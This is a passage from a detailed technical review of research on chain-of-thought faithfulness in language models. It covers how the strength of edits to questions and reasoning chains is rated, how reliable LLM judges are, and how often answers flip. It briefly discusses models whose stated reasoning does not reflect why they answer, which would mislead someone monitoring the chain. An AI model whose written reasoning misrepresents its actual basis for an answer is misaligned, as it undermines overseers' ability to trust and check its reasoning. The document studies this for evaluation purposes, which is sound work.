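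The evaluator could also use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, to check which options the altered chain implies. The evidence comes from simpler tasks and is mixed. Li and colleagues used an NLI model to keep only altered sentences that it classified as contradicting the original with over 90% confidence. Two annotators checked 200 of the pairs and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them. But the program that altered the sentences was designed to change the meaning of every one, and the check didn't measure how many real changes the NLI model missed. In Frias's test, an NLI model had an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of instructions and 0.53 on the separately written set, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.71.

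The most direct approach is to get answer probabilities from a separate reference model. The model would read the question and the chain before and after the edit, and the evaluator would compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer option. The figures below are invented for the saltwater example and assume that the reference model applies the original chain's method to each version of the question.

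| Water in the question | 975 g | 1,000 g | 1,025 g | 2,500 g | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 g (original) | 5% | 5% | 85% | 5% | – |
| 500 g | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0.65 |
| 975 g | 5% | 85% | 5% | 5% | 0.80 |

The probability of the leading alternative separates the two edits more clearly than total variation distance, which is large for both. That probability is 30% with 500 grams of water and 85% with 975 grams, which matches the difference between removing support for the original answer (strength 2) and moving that support to another option (strength 3).

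This measure works only if the reference model's answer depends on the written argument. A capable model might choose the option that overcooked bacon blackens because of its training, whatever the chain says, and every edit to the chain would then appear weak. The evaluator could instruct the model to choose the option that the written argument supports, but the model would then be doing much the same job as a judge.

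## Can a language model rate perturbation strength reliably?

Le and colleagues' third automatic measure was an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate texts by written criteria. They chose Google's Gemini 3 Flash for its balance of reasoning ability and cost. Its ratings were much closer to the human ratings than either formula's scores were, but some were still wrong, and those errors affect the flip rates.

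### What the judge reads and returns

The judge rates one altered text at a time.

1. A system instruction describes the model as an expert at evaluating perturbation strength and sets out the same four levels that the human annotators used.
2. The prompt gives four worked examples from the same dataset, one for each level, with a reason for each rating. Altered questions and altered chains have separate examples.
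3. The prompt then gives the original question, the original chain of thought and the altered question or chain.
4. The model returns a rating from 0 to 3.

The prompt doesn't include the tested model's answer before or after the edit, so the judge can't base its rating on whether the answer changed. But some chains, like the one about sandals, stop before naming an option, so the judge has to infer which answer they support. The prompt also omits the note telling annotators they can look up unfamiliar people and things. If an edit replaces Eminem with a lesser-known rapper, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

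Le and colleagues avoided using GPT-4o-mini as the judge because it had written the altered texts. Models often show self-preference bias, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a tendency to favour their own responses when judging. Earlier research summarised in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that the bias is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text. However, *UDA* (2025) found biases from −38% to +90% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, so some judges underrated their own answers.

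These studies concern the quality of responses, so it is unclear how a model's preference for its own writing would affect its ratings of strength. A more direct risk is that the writer and the judge would make the same mistake. If GPT-4o-mini wrote a harmless edit and took it for a serious mistake, it might also rate it as serious. Using another company's model as the judge is a simple precaution, although two models can still misread the same edit.

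### Agreement with the human ratings

Le and colleagues tested the judge on the same 80 altered chains and 80 altered questions as the two formulas.

| Agreement with the primary annotator | Altered chains | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.888 | 0.885 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.877 | 0.867 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.801 | 0.787 |

With 80 items, the 95% interval for either Pearson correlation runs from about 0.83 to 0.93. The judge is clearly better than chance, but we can't tell whether it is better at rating chains or questions.

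The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line, and a constant difference between them does not affect it. If a judge rates every true 0 as 1, every true 1 as 2 and every true 2 as 3, its Pearson correlation is 1 even though every rating is wrong. If the three levels are equally common, its linear weighted kappa is only 0.18.

The Spearman correlation uses only rank order, so it suits a scale with unequal steps, and it can differ a lot from the Pearson correlation. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a judge's ratings of health advice had a Pearson correlation of 0.57 with the average of three human raters and a Spearman correlation of 0.72. That can happen when a judge gets the order roughly right but spaces its scores differently from the human raters. Le and colleagues' two correlations are almost equal, so there is no sign of this problem.

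Kappa matters most for a flip test, because FR(3) depends on exactly which items get a 3. Agreement can be a stricter test than correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three human raters on 1,994 answers. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those agreed with individual raters at least about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

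Le and colleagues don't report how many ratings matched exactly, but we can estimate it roughly. If both sets of ratings were spread evenly over the four levels, the figures for chains would fit 18 errors of one level and one of two levels, and the figures for questions would fit 19 and one. The judge would then be wrong on about a quarter of the items, nearly always by one level. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when four judges scored student essays from 1 to 6. On essays written to earn particular scores, the judges had Pearson correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 but gave the exact score only 58% to 77% of the time.

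### The judge had more information

Le and colleagues conclude that the question's context and the criteria are essential for rating strength. This is plausible, but the formulas used neither, so the experiment changed both the rating method and the information it used.

| | Only the two versions of the text | Question, options, original chain and criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Tested | Not tested |
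| Judge | Not tested | Tested |

Filling in the bottom left cell would show how much the judge depends on the extra information. The researchers could give Gemini 3 Flash only the original and altered texts, ask how much the meaning had changed, and measure how far the correlation falls. Comparing the methods in the right-hand column would show how much the judge adds when both have the context. The formula there could use the change in a reference model's answer probabilities, though it couldn't use written criteria. If its correlation were also near 0.88, the judge's high correlation would be mostly due to the context.

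The researchers could also remove the criteria and the worked examples separately. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured set of criteria with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. The size of the effect changed with a different judge and different texts, and on hard items its direction changed too. So even if Le and colleagues' criteria helped their judge, we can't assume they would help another judge as much.

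### The ratings came from one annotator

The judge was meant to match the primary annotator's ratings, and its examples came from the same rated set. None of the 80 test items appeared among the examples, so they did not reveal the test answers. But the examples, which the second annotator also received, probably conveyed the primary annotator's thresholds. If so, the judge would agree less with an equally careful person who used different thresholds.

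The judge's kappa with the primary annotator is higher than the second annotator's for chains (0.801 against 0.649) but lower for questions (0.787 against 0.855). The second annotator rated only 18 items of each kind, so neither comparison shows whether the judge is better or worse than a trained person. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Six annotators and a judge labelled the same 90 items for rule violations in chatbot responses. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between annotators.

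The choice of human target can greatly change a judge's measured agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one of several experts is an easier test, but the drop also suggests that the experts often disagreed. When people agree closely, a judge's errors are easier to identify. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so any large disagreement with a judge was probably an error by the judge. We can't yet draw that conclusion about ratings of perturbation strength, particularly for chains in the middle of the scale.

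Adding more model judges wouldn't replace additional human annotators, because the judges can share a standard that differs from the human one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three people who scored legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet each judge's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score.

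### Would the judge give the same rating twice?

Le and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the stability of their ratings is unknown. A commercial model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

On other tasks, estimates of how consistently a model repeats its own judgments vary widely. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 judges five times at temperature zero and found agreement of at least 95.54%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 items (86.6%) from tasks with ordered scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models mark 15 bar exam answers three times each. Agreement between a model's own runs, where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945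 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Individual ratings can be unstable even when their total is stable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, then repeated the comparison unchanged. The outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Such changes would not cancel out in FR(3). If five items move from 2 to 3 and five others move from 3 to 2, the number of strong perturbations stays the same, but the flip rate is now calculated on a different set of items.

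The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, 41.6% of outcomes differed from those under the original prompt. The shorter prompts also gave more repeatable results, with 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changing on a rerun. Le and colleagues' prompt also asks only for a rating, so it may give stable results too, but Yorke's experiment shows that a judge's verdicts can barely change when one prompt is rerun and still differ under another prompt.

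Most of the unstable cases in Yorke's experiment were close calls. On a rerun, 43.4% of tied prompts changed outcome, compared with about 5% of prompts with a clear winner. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that leading judges have the most trouble with fine distinctions. We therefore expect Gemini 3 Flash to be least stable on edits near a boundary between levels, which are also the hardest for people to rate.

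Averaging several runs helps less than it seems. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to decide ten times whether each answer was correct. If two ratings of the same item have a correlation of ρ, then *N* ratings contain as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the main set of items, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A judge that misunderstands an edit will usually misunderstand it again. Repeat runs can identify borderline items, but they can't reveal a consistent error.

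### How rating errors change the flip rates

Suppose that a model flips on 80% of perturbations with a true strength of 3 and 40% of those with a true strength of 2. If a fifth of the items rated 3 are really 2s, the observed flip rate is

$$\text{observed FR}(3) = 0.8 \times 80\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 72\%$$

Every additional 10% of mislabelled items lowers the observed rate by 4 percentage points. If 10% of the questions and 30% of the chains rated 3 were really 2s, the observed rates would be 76% and 68%, even though the model responds equally to both.

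Such a difference can arise even if the judge is equally accurate on questions and chains. In the next example, the judge correctly rates 85% of true 3s and mistakes 10% of true 2s for 3s, whether it is rating a question or a chain. It never rates a 0 or a 1 as a 3. The only difference is that strong edits are common among the questions and rare among the chains. (The numbers are invented, but for most models Le and colleagues' judge rated fewer than 10% of the single-mistake chains as strong.)

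| | 1,000 questions | 1,000 chains |
|---|---|---|
| True strength 3 | 400 | 80 |
| True strength 2 | 300 | 300 |
| True 3s rated 3 | 340 | 68 |
| True 2s rated 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of items rated 3 that are really 2s | 8% | 31% |
| **Observed FR(3)** | **77%** | **68%** |

The same 30 mistakes make up a much larger share of the small group of chains. High agreement on a varied test set therefore doesn't guarantee that most of the few chains rated 3 in the flip test are strong. Le and colleagues acknowledge that 2s can be mistaken for 3s, but their evidence is the disagreements between their two annotators rather than a breakdown of the judge's errors.

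These rating errors could easily create a false gap of 5 or 10 points, but probably not one of 30. If the true flip rates are 80% at strength 3 and 40% at strength 2, a 30-point gap would require three-quarters of the chains rated 3 to actually be 2s, even if every question was rated correctly.

Rating errors can also distort FR(0). If the true flip rate is 5% at strength 0 and 15% at strength 1, mistaking some 1s for 0s changes FR(0) little. But if one in ten items rated 0 were really a 3 that flips 80% of the time, the observed FR(0) would be 12.5%. The high correlations suggest the judge rarely makes errors this large.

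### Errors related to the flip itself

These calculations assume that the mislabelled items flip as often as others of the same true strength. That may not hold, because the judge and the tested model are both language models reading the same edit, and both might miss a subtle change of wording. The judge would then rate a strong edit too low and the tested model would keep its answer. The flip rate among the edits still rated 3 would therefore be too high, making the model look more responsive than it is.

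Such errors can substantially bias an estimate, as Farahat (2026) shows in *Who Is the Regression About?*, which used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not. Almost every job the model labelled remote was remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. Among otherwise similar jobs, the missed ones paid about 8% more than those it found. The estimated pay advantage of remote work was about 9% using the model's labels and about 15% after correction. Most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. Checking only the postings labelled remote would have revealed almost none of this, just as checking only the perturbations rated 3 can't reveal the strong ones that the judge rated lower.

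### Correcting for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for judgments with two possible outcomes. Applied to whether an edit is strong, their formula is

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where *p* is the share that the judge rates as strong, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of truly strong edits that it rates as strong, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of other edits that it correctly rates as not strong. If the judge rates 10% of chains as strong, with *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.85 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.95, the corrected share is 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%. An evaluator could make this correction separately for the edits that flipped the answer and those that didn't, using error rates measured in each group, and then recalculate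 FR(3). This would also deal with errors related to the flip.

The judge's error rates need to be estimated separately for questions and chains. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. Mistral Large's raw judgments put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing that model's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the best correction method put the more accurate model ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

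Le and colleagues' human ratings are too few for a precise correction. If 20 of the 80 chains had a true strength of 3 and the judge got 17 of them right, its accuracy on strong chains would be 85%, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 95%. Dividing the strong chains into flipped and unflipped items would leave fewer in each group.

An easier check is to repeat the analysis with a second judge. *RAW* (2026), which estimates the effects of refusals by deployed chatbots, did this for its refusal labels and found that the overall pattern held. It also calculated how much mislabelling, if related to the outcome, would reverse the direction of each result. Le and colleagues could repeat their analysis using the flips they have already recorded, since a second judge would only need to rate the existing edits. If both judges gave similar flip rates at each strength, we could be more confident that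 the results don't depend on the choice of judge, although the two judges might still share some errors.

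## What happens when questions and chains of thought are altered equally strongly?

With an LLM judge, Le and colleagues could rate far more edits than a person could. They first rated the single-step mistakes that Tutek and colleagues had used in their flip test, then compared questions and chains of thought that had been altered equally strongly.

### Most of the existing mistakes were weak

The audit covered 16 sets of altered chains, one for each combination of four models and four datasets. In every dataset, more than half of the chains had a strength of 0 or 1. For most models, fewer than 10% had a strength of 3.

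The shortage of strong mistakes is unsurprising given how the prompt was written. It gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the answer options and a single sentence of the chain, with an instruction to rewrite the sentence "with at least one mistake added". It didn't require the mistake to change the answer, and it left out the later steps, so GPT-4o-mini had no information about whether any of them depended on the sentence. The rule that doubtful edits get the lower rating may also explain some of the shortage.

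The shortage of strong mistakes limits how high the flip rates could have been. Tutek and colleagues counted a question as flipped if any of its altered chains changed the answer. The 96 questions that Le and colleagues sampled had about 4.7 altered chains each. If 10% of altered chains contain a strong mistake, there are about 47 such chains for every 100 questions, so at most 47% of questions have one. A model that changed its answer after every strong mistake, and at no other time, would have a flip rate of 47% or less. It would look unfaithful on the other questions because none of their altered chains contained a strong mistake. Tutek and colleagues' explanation for why the test underestimates faithfulness was that models restore missing facts, but weak mistakes could cause an underestimate even if models never did this.

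The audit did not cover the mistakes in the original add-mistake test. Lanham and colleagues considered whether scores were high on AQuA and LogiQA because both tasks involve logical reasoning, which might make it clearer which answer follows from the stated steps. If so, a mistake on these tasks would also be more likely to point to a different answer, making it a stronger perturbation. They doubted this explanation because faithfulness also varied with model size, but both factors could matter.

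Researchers still interpret the test this way. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) inserts errors at intervals of 20% along the chain and lets the model continue. If the model still answers correctly, the paper treats this as a sign that the model is not faithfully following its reasoning. That conclusion holds only if the errors are strong enough to justify a different answer.

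### Scoring a model at a fixed strength

To separate a model's behaviour from the mix of edits, Le and colleagues calculate a flip rate for each strength. For edit *i*, let *s*<sub>i</sub> be its strength, *y*<sub>i</sub> the model's answer before the edit and *y*′<sub>i</sub> the answer after it. Then

$$\text{FR}(s) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i = s \text{ and } y_i \neq y'_i\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i = s\}}$$

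where **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If 50 edits have a strength of 3 and the model changes its answer after 40 of them, FR(3) is 80%. The other edits in the test make no difference to this figure.

Responsive self-consistency is FR(3), where higher is better, and robust self-consistency is FR(0), where lower is better. The overall score is the difference between them:

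$$\text{overall self-consistency} = \text{FR}(3) - \text{FR}(0)$$

A model scores 100 points if it changes its answer after every strong edit and no negligible one, and 0 if it changes its answer equally often after both, even if it does so often. Medical statisticians use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to summarise how well a test detects a disease without raising false alarms.

Models with the same overall score can behave very differently. A model with an FR(3) of 90% and an FR(0) of 40% scores 50, and so does a model with 55% and 5%. The first usually responds to a new argument but often changes its answer for no reason, while the second rarely changes its answer for no reason but doesn't respond to almost half of the strong edits. Edits of strength 1 or 2 do not affect the score.

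FR(3) also counts any change of answer, including a change to the wrong option. In the saltwater question with 975 grams of water, a model that switched its answer to 2,500 grams rather than to 1,000 would still count as responsive.

### Where the answers came from

The four models and four datasets are the same as in the unlearning experiment. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have about eight billion parameters or fewer.

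Le and colleagues reused the answers that Tutek and colleagues had recorded for altered chains, but they had to create new data for altered questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote one altered version of each question for each model, in the same way as for the human ratings. It worked from each model's own chain, so each of the four models had its own set of altered questions. The tested model then gave an answer letter without first writing a chain, and the researchers compared this letter with its original answer.

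The researchers also tried a version in which the model wrote a new chain for the altered question before answering. The flip rates were similar and still generally higher than those for altered chains. The main results use the immediate answers so that only the question differs between the two answers being compared.

### Altered questions flip more answers

At equal strength, altering the question usually flipped more answers than altering the chain of thought. A different mix of strengths therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of edit in earlier flip tests. Flip rates generally rose with strength for both kinds, which is some evidence that the strength ratings capture something the models respond to.

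The difference was present even at strength 0, where FR(0) often exceeded 20% for altered questions but stayed close to zero for altered chains. An FR(0) above 20% means that more than one in five harmless changes led to a new answer. At strength 3, nearly all the models had high flip rates for questions, while their flip rates for chains were lower and varied more.

LLaMA-8B on ARC-Challenge shows one of the largest gaps. Each FR(0) figure below is FR(3) minus the overall score. Le and colleagues report FR(3) to the nearest whole number.

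| LLaMA-8B on ARC-Challenge | Altered chains | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| FR(3) | 29% | 84% |
| FR(0) | about 4% | about 16% |
| Overall score | 24.7 | 68.5 |

The judge's rating errors alone cannot explain a 55-point gap in FR(3). The FR(3) for chains also changes how to interpret the earlier add-mistake result, in which adding a mistake changed LLaMA-8B's answer on only 16.15% of ARC-Challenge questions. Weak mistakes partly explain that low rate, but the model also kept its answer after 71% of the strong ones.

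When questions are altered, models tend to change an answer that they should keep. In the feathers and nails example, the second litre of nails had a perturbation strength of 0, but the model still changed its answer.

When the chain of thought is altered, models tend to keep an answer that the chain no longer supports. For example, one question asks how a red giant star differs from main sequence stars such as the Sun. The options are that it burns at a cooler temperature (A), is always larger than other suns (B), has greater density and gravity (C), or fuses hydrogen to make helium (D). In the original chain, the star has exhausted its hydrogen fuel and become much larger and cooler, so the model chooses A. In the altered chain, the star has gained hydrogen fuel and become much smaller and hotter, but the model still chooses A.

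Le and colleagues class this as a strong perturbation because "hotter" removes the support for A and the extra hydrogen can support D. The model clearly failed to respond to the edit, since the chain now contradicts its answer. The rating is more debatable, because a star that shrinks should become denser, which supports C. A careful reader might therefore say that the edit removes support for A without clearly favouring one alternative, and rate it a 2. Option A is also the best answer scientifically, so the model may have relied on background knowledge about stars. That would suit a user who wanted a correct answer, but the chain would mislead someone monitoring it about why the model chose A.

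### The choice of test changes the ranking

The overall scores for all 16 combinations show how much the verdict on a model depends on what the evaluator alters.

| Dataset | Model | Altered chains | Altered questions | Questions minus chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | LLaMA-3B | 70.7 | 53.6 | −17.1 |
| | LLaMA-8B | 24.7 | 68.5 | 43.8 |
| | Mistral | 36.2 | 51.9 | 15.7 |
| | Phi-3 | 34.5 | 63.3 | 28.8 |
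| OpenBookQA | LLaMA-3B | 45.2 | 37.8 | −7.4 |
| | LLaMA-8B | 34.7 | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| | Mistral | 45.9 | 47.7 | 1.8 |
| | Phi-3 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 5.4 |
| Sports | LLaMA-3B | 96.0 | 12.6 | −83.4 |
| | LLaMA-8B | 47.2 | 60.9 | 13.7 |
| | Mistral | 23.2 | 41.0 | 17.8 |
| | Phi-3 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 7.4 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA-3B | 37.5 | 37.2 | −0.3 |
| | LLaMA-8B | 50.1 | 42.3 | −7.8 |
| | Mistral | 55.2 | 57.8 | 2.6 |
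| | Phi-3 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 0.0 |

The score is higher for questions in ten combinations, higher for chains in five and tied in one. LLaMA-3B accounts for four of the five combinations where the score is higher for chains.

On average, the two tests give similar scores, 49.0 for questions and 46.5 for chains. Without LLaMA-3B on Sports, the averages are 51.4 and 43.2. The scores are close even though altered questions flip many more answers, because the overall score subtracts the unjustified flips. If FR(0) is 20 points higher for questions, FR(3) must also be 20 points higher to produce the same score. Altered questions have a stronger effect on these models, but the models distinguish justified flips from unjustified ones only slightly better than they do with altered chains.

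The rankings can differ more than the averages. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-8B ranks as the least self-consistent of the four models when chains are altered and the most self-consistent when questions are altered. On StrategyQA, however, both tests put the models in the same order (Mistral, Phi-3, LLaMA-8B, LLaMA-3B), and no model's two scores differ by more than 8 points. On Sports, the two orders also match if LLaMA-3B is left out.

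Le and colleagues describe LLaMA-3B as generally strong under altered chains and weak under altered questions, and LLaMA-8B as the opposite. The table only partly supports this. With altered chains, LLaMA-3B scores highest on ARC-Challenge and Sports, but third on OpenBookQA and last on StrategyQA. Phi-3 leads on OpenBookQA and Mistral on StrategyQA in both tests. Le and colleagues regard such agreement between the tests as stronger evidence of self-consistency than a high score on one.

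The researchers recommend judging a model against other models under the same type of perturbation. By this standard, LLaMA-8B has low responsive self-consistency for chains on ARC-Challenge because the other models' FR(3) is higher than its 29%, not because 29% is lower than its own 84% for questions. Matching the strength of the two types helps to show which affects a model more, but grading the model also requires a standard for a good flip rate. No one has established one for either type, so other models have to serve as the reference, although ranking the four models can't show whether all of them are poor.

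### LLaMA-3B on the Sports questions

The largest exception to the general pattern is LLaMA-3B on Sports, a set of questions on whether invented sentences about athletes are plausible. It scored 96.0 for altered chains and 12.6 for altered questions. Since a flip rate can't exceed 100%, the first score means FR(3) was at least 96% and FR(0) at most 4%. The model almost always followed its written reasoning here but responded much less to changes in the question.

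Le and colleagues suggest that data contamination may explain the low score for questions. If LLaMA-3B saw some of the test questions during training, it may have memorised the answers and repeated them when it read the altered versions. They cite an experiment in which Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately trained a model on test questions, then showed it one of the original answer options alongside reworded versions with the same meaning. The model tended to pick the exact wording it had seen, which it did not do without the training. Le and colleagues did not test LLaMA-3B for contamination.

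There is some reason to suspect that Sports is contaminated. It belongs to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an earlier release in the same family, flagged 95% of BIG-Bench Hard as contaminated and estimated that this raised scores by 26 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) also found substantial overlap between BIG-Bench Hard and two older training datasets, one of which Meta used for the first Llama models.

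However, memorised answers should usually be correct, and LLaMA-3B's answers to Sports questions often weren't. In Tutek and colleagues' tests, it answered 50.0% correctly without a chain of thought, no better than guessing between two options, and 56.1% with one. LLaMA-8B is a better candidate for memorisation because it answered 82.2% correctly without a chain. Yet it had the highest score of the four models for altered Sports questions, 60.9.

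The result for altered chains is also hard to reconcile with memorisation. The question keeps its original wording in that test, so a memorised answer should be especially easy to recall, but LLaMA-3B changed its answer after at least 96% of the strong edits to the chain.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of contamination, training on examples of the same task and training on the test questions themselves. Training on similar examples could teach LLaMA-3B the format of Sports questions, but only training on the test questions would give it answers to remember.

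Outside researchers could test for the second kind, because LLaMA-3B's parameters are public. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses CoDeC, a method that needs only the model's token probabilities. The evaluator measures the model's confidence in a test item, then again after adding other items from the same dataset to the prompt. The extra items usually make a model more confident about text it has not seen but tend to disrupt its recall of memorised text. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls.

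Another check is to reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) replaced MMLU exam questions with versions that referred to their subject indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell by 20 percentage points in both law and ethics. Such a drop suggests that a model had relied on familiar wording, although indirect questions may also be harder to understand. The test would be of little use for LLaMA-3B on Sports, because its accuracy is already at the level of guessing and has almost no room to fall.

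A simpler explanation is that LLaMA-3B has a default answer. If it labels nearly every sentence plausible when it has no chain, then editing the sentence will rarely change its answer, and its accuracy will be close to 50% as long as about half of the sentences are plausible. A chain that supports the other answer could still change the model's response. This would explain its two unusual scores and its poor accuracy. An evaluator could check by counting how often the model chose each option before any edits, using answers the researchers already have.

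## Does an equal strength rating make the comparison fair?

Le and colleagues built one strength scale to compare altered questions and altered chains of thought fairly, yet they advise evaluators to compare a model only with others under the same type of perturbation. If a rating of 3 means the same thing for a question and a chain, it seems that LLaMA-8B's flip rates on ARC-Challenge, 84% for altered questions and 29% for altered chains, should be directly comparable. They base their advice on the finding that altered questions generally affect models more, but they don't establish why. The reasons could involve the models or the tests.

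### What the scale makes equal

The judge applies the same criteria to both types of edit, so comparing chain edits rated 3 with question edits rated 3 avoids setting mostly weak chain edits against mostly strong question edits.

The rating does not cover everything else the model reads before it answers, which differs between the tests.

| Test | Question | Chain of thought | Support for the original answer after a strong edit |
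|---|---|---|---|
| Altered chain | Original | Altered | The question |
| Altered question, main analysis | Altered | None | Usually none |
| Altered question, extra check | Altered | Newly written | Usually none |
| Not run | Altered | Original | The chain |

The strong edit to the saltwater question changes the water from 1,000 to 975 grams. The model reads only the new question, and nothing in it supports the old answer of 1,025 grams. An equally strong edit to the chain would change it to state that the student used 975 grams of water and got 1,000 grams of saltwater. But the model would still read the original question, with 1,000 grams of water, which gives 1,025. A careful reader would change the answer after the question edit but might well keep it after the chain edit.

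The prompt for altered chains also has an instruction to give the most likely answer "given all of the above", which includes the question. A model that relies on the question over a faulty chain is arguably following this instruction.

### When the correct answer changes

A strong edit to a question often changes the correct answer. When it does, a model that answers both versions correctly will change its answer, whether or not it uses the reasoning it wrote.

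Suppose a model always answers correctly and, on both tests, writes sound arguments but ignores them. It would change its answer after every strong question edit and never after a negligible one, so its overall score for altered questions would be 100, the best possible. It would never change its answer after a chain edit, so its score for altered chains would be 0.

The four tested models are much less accurate than this, but their results hint at the same problem. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the overall score for altered questions has a correlation of 0.79 with the accuracy that Tutek and colleagues measured without a chain, or 0.69 without LLaMA-3B on Sports, the most unusual combination. For altered chains, the correlations are −0.49 and −0.17. These are rough estimates, since the combinations share four models and four datasets. But if accurate models were simply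 more self-consistent, we would expect a positive correlation for chains too. The score for altered questions therefore seems to depend partly on how well a model answers questions.

### What remains in an altered chain

The unaltered steps of a chain also support the original answer. The scale partly accounts for this, because an edit should get a 2 instead of a 3 if that support is still very strong. But the judge has to decide how much support is left, which is hard when a chain contradicts itself, as the altered bacon chain does.

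Altered questions rarely contain such conflicts. Nothing in the altered question shows that the student originally used 1,000 grams of water or suggests that the new amount is wrong. But the model can check claims in a chain against the question, the other steps and what it learned in training, so a mistake such as "Snow is warm" is easy to recognise.

GPT-4o-mini's prompts probably add to this difference. Unlike the prompt for editing questions, the prompt for editing chain steps did not include the whole chain, so GPT-4o-mini could not make a mistake in one step fit the steps around it. Le and colleagues don't expect the different prompts to matter much, because they compare only edits of the same strength. Matching edits by strength accounts for their size but not for how believable they are. An evaluator could rate believability separately and check whether models follow strong chain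 edits more often when the mistakes are harder to spot.

The matched groups also contain different questions. Each question has one altered version but several altered chains, so questions with long chains count more in the results for chains. The few strong chain edits may come from an unusual set of questions, such as those with very short arguments. Comparing the two types only on questions that have a strong edit of each would remove this difference but leave a small sample.

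### Answering with and without a chain

In the main analysis, the model answers altered questions without writing a chain of thought. This analysis relies on the model having given the same answer to the original question with and without a chain of thought.

However, the judge rates the edit against the original chain, which the model neither reads nor writes when it answers immediately. The test assumes that the model would still reach its answer by the argument in that chain. Giving the same answer with and without the chain is weak evidence for this, especially on yes-or-no questions, where two unrelated methods could agree half the time by chance.

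When Le and colleagues checked their results with newly written chains, flip rates were similar to those for immediate answers on all four datasets. The lack of a chain is therefore unlikely to be the main reason altered questions flip more answers.

The check doesn't remove the other imbalance: only the altered chain test makes the model choose between a question and a chain that support different answers. In the other test, the model writes a new chain based on the altered question, so the two normally support the same answer.

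### The selection of questions

Judging from Tutek and colleagues' percentages, keeping only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought removed 17% of the ARC-Challenge questions for LLaMA-8B (leaving 192 of 230) and 29% of the Sports questions for Phi-3 (leaving 163 of 228).

On the excluded questions, writing a chain changed the model's answer. Leaving them out probably lowers the flip rate for altered chains, though neither study tested this.

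For LLaMA-8B on ARC-Challenge, we can estimate the largest effect this selection could have. Suppose strong chain edits were as common among the 38 excluded questions as among the others, and every strong edit to an excluded question's chain changed the answer. FR(3) over all 230 questions would then rise from 29% to about 41%, which is less than half the 84% for altered questions. The selection could matter more for other combinations, particularly those with more excluded questions.

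It is also unclear which questions the comparison used. Le and colleagues describe each dataset as having 230 questions and say that the models originally gave the same answers to them with and without a chain. This can't be true of every question, because on Sports, Phi-3 was right 61.0% of the time without a chain and 78.9% with one, so at least 17.9% of its answers must have differed.

If the comparison included those questions, some altered questions may have counted as flips only because the model gave its original answer after a chain and its new answer immediately. This would raise the flip rate at every strength and could explain part of the surprisingly high FR(0). The check with new chains is reassuring because both answers then follow a chain and the flip rates were still similar.

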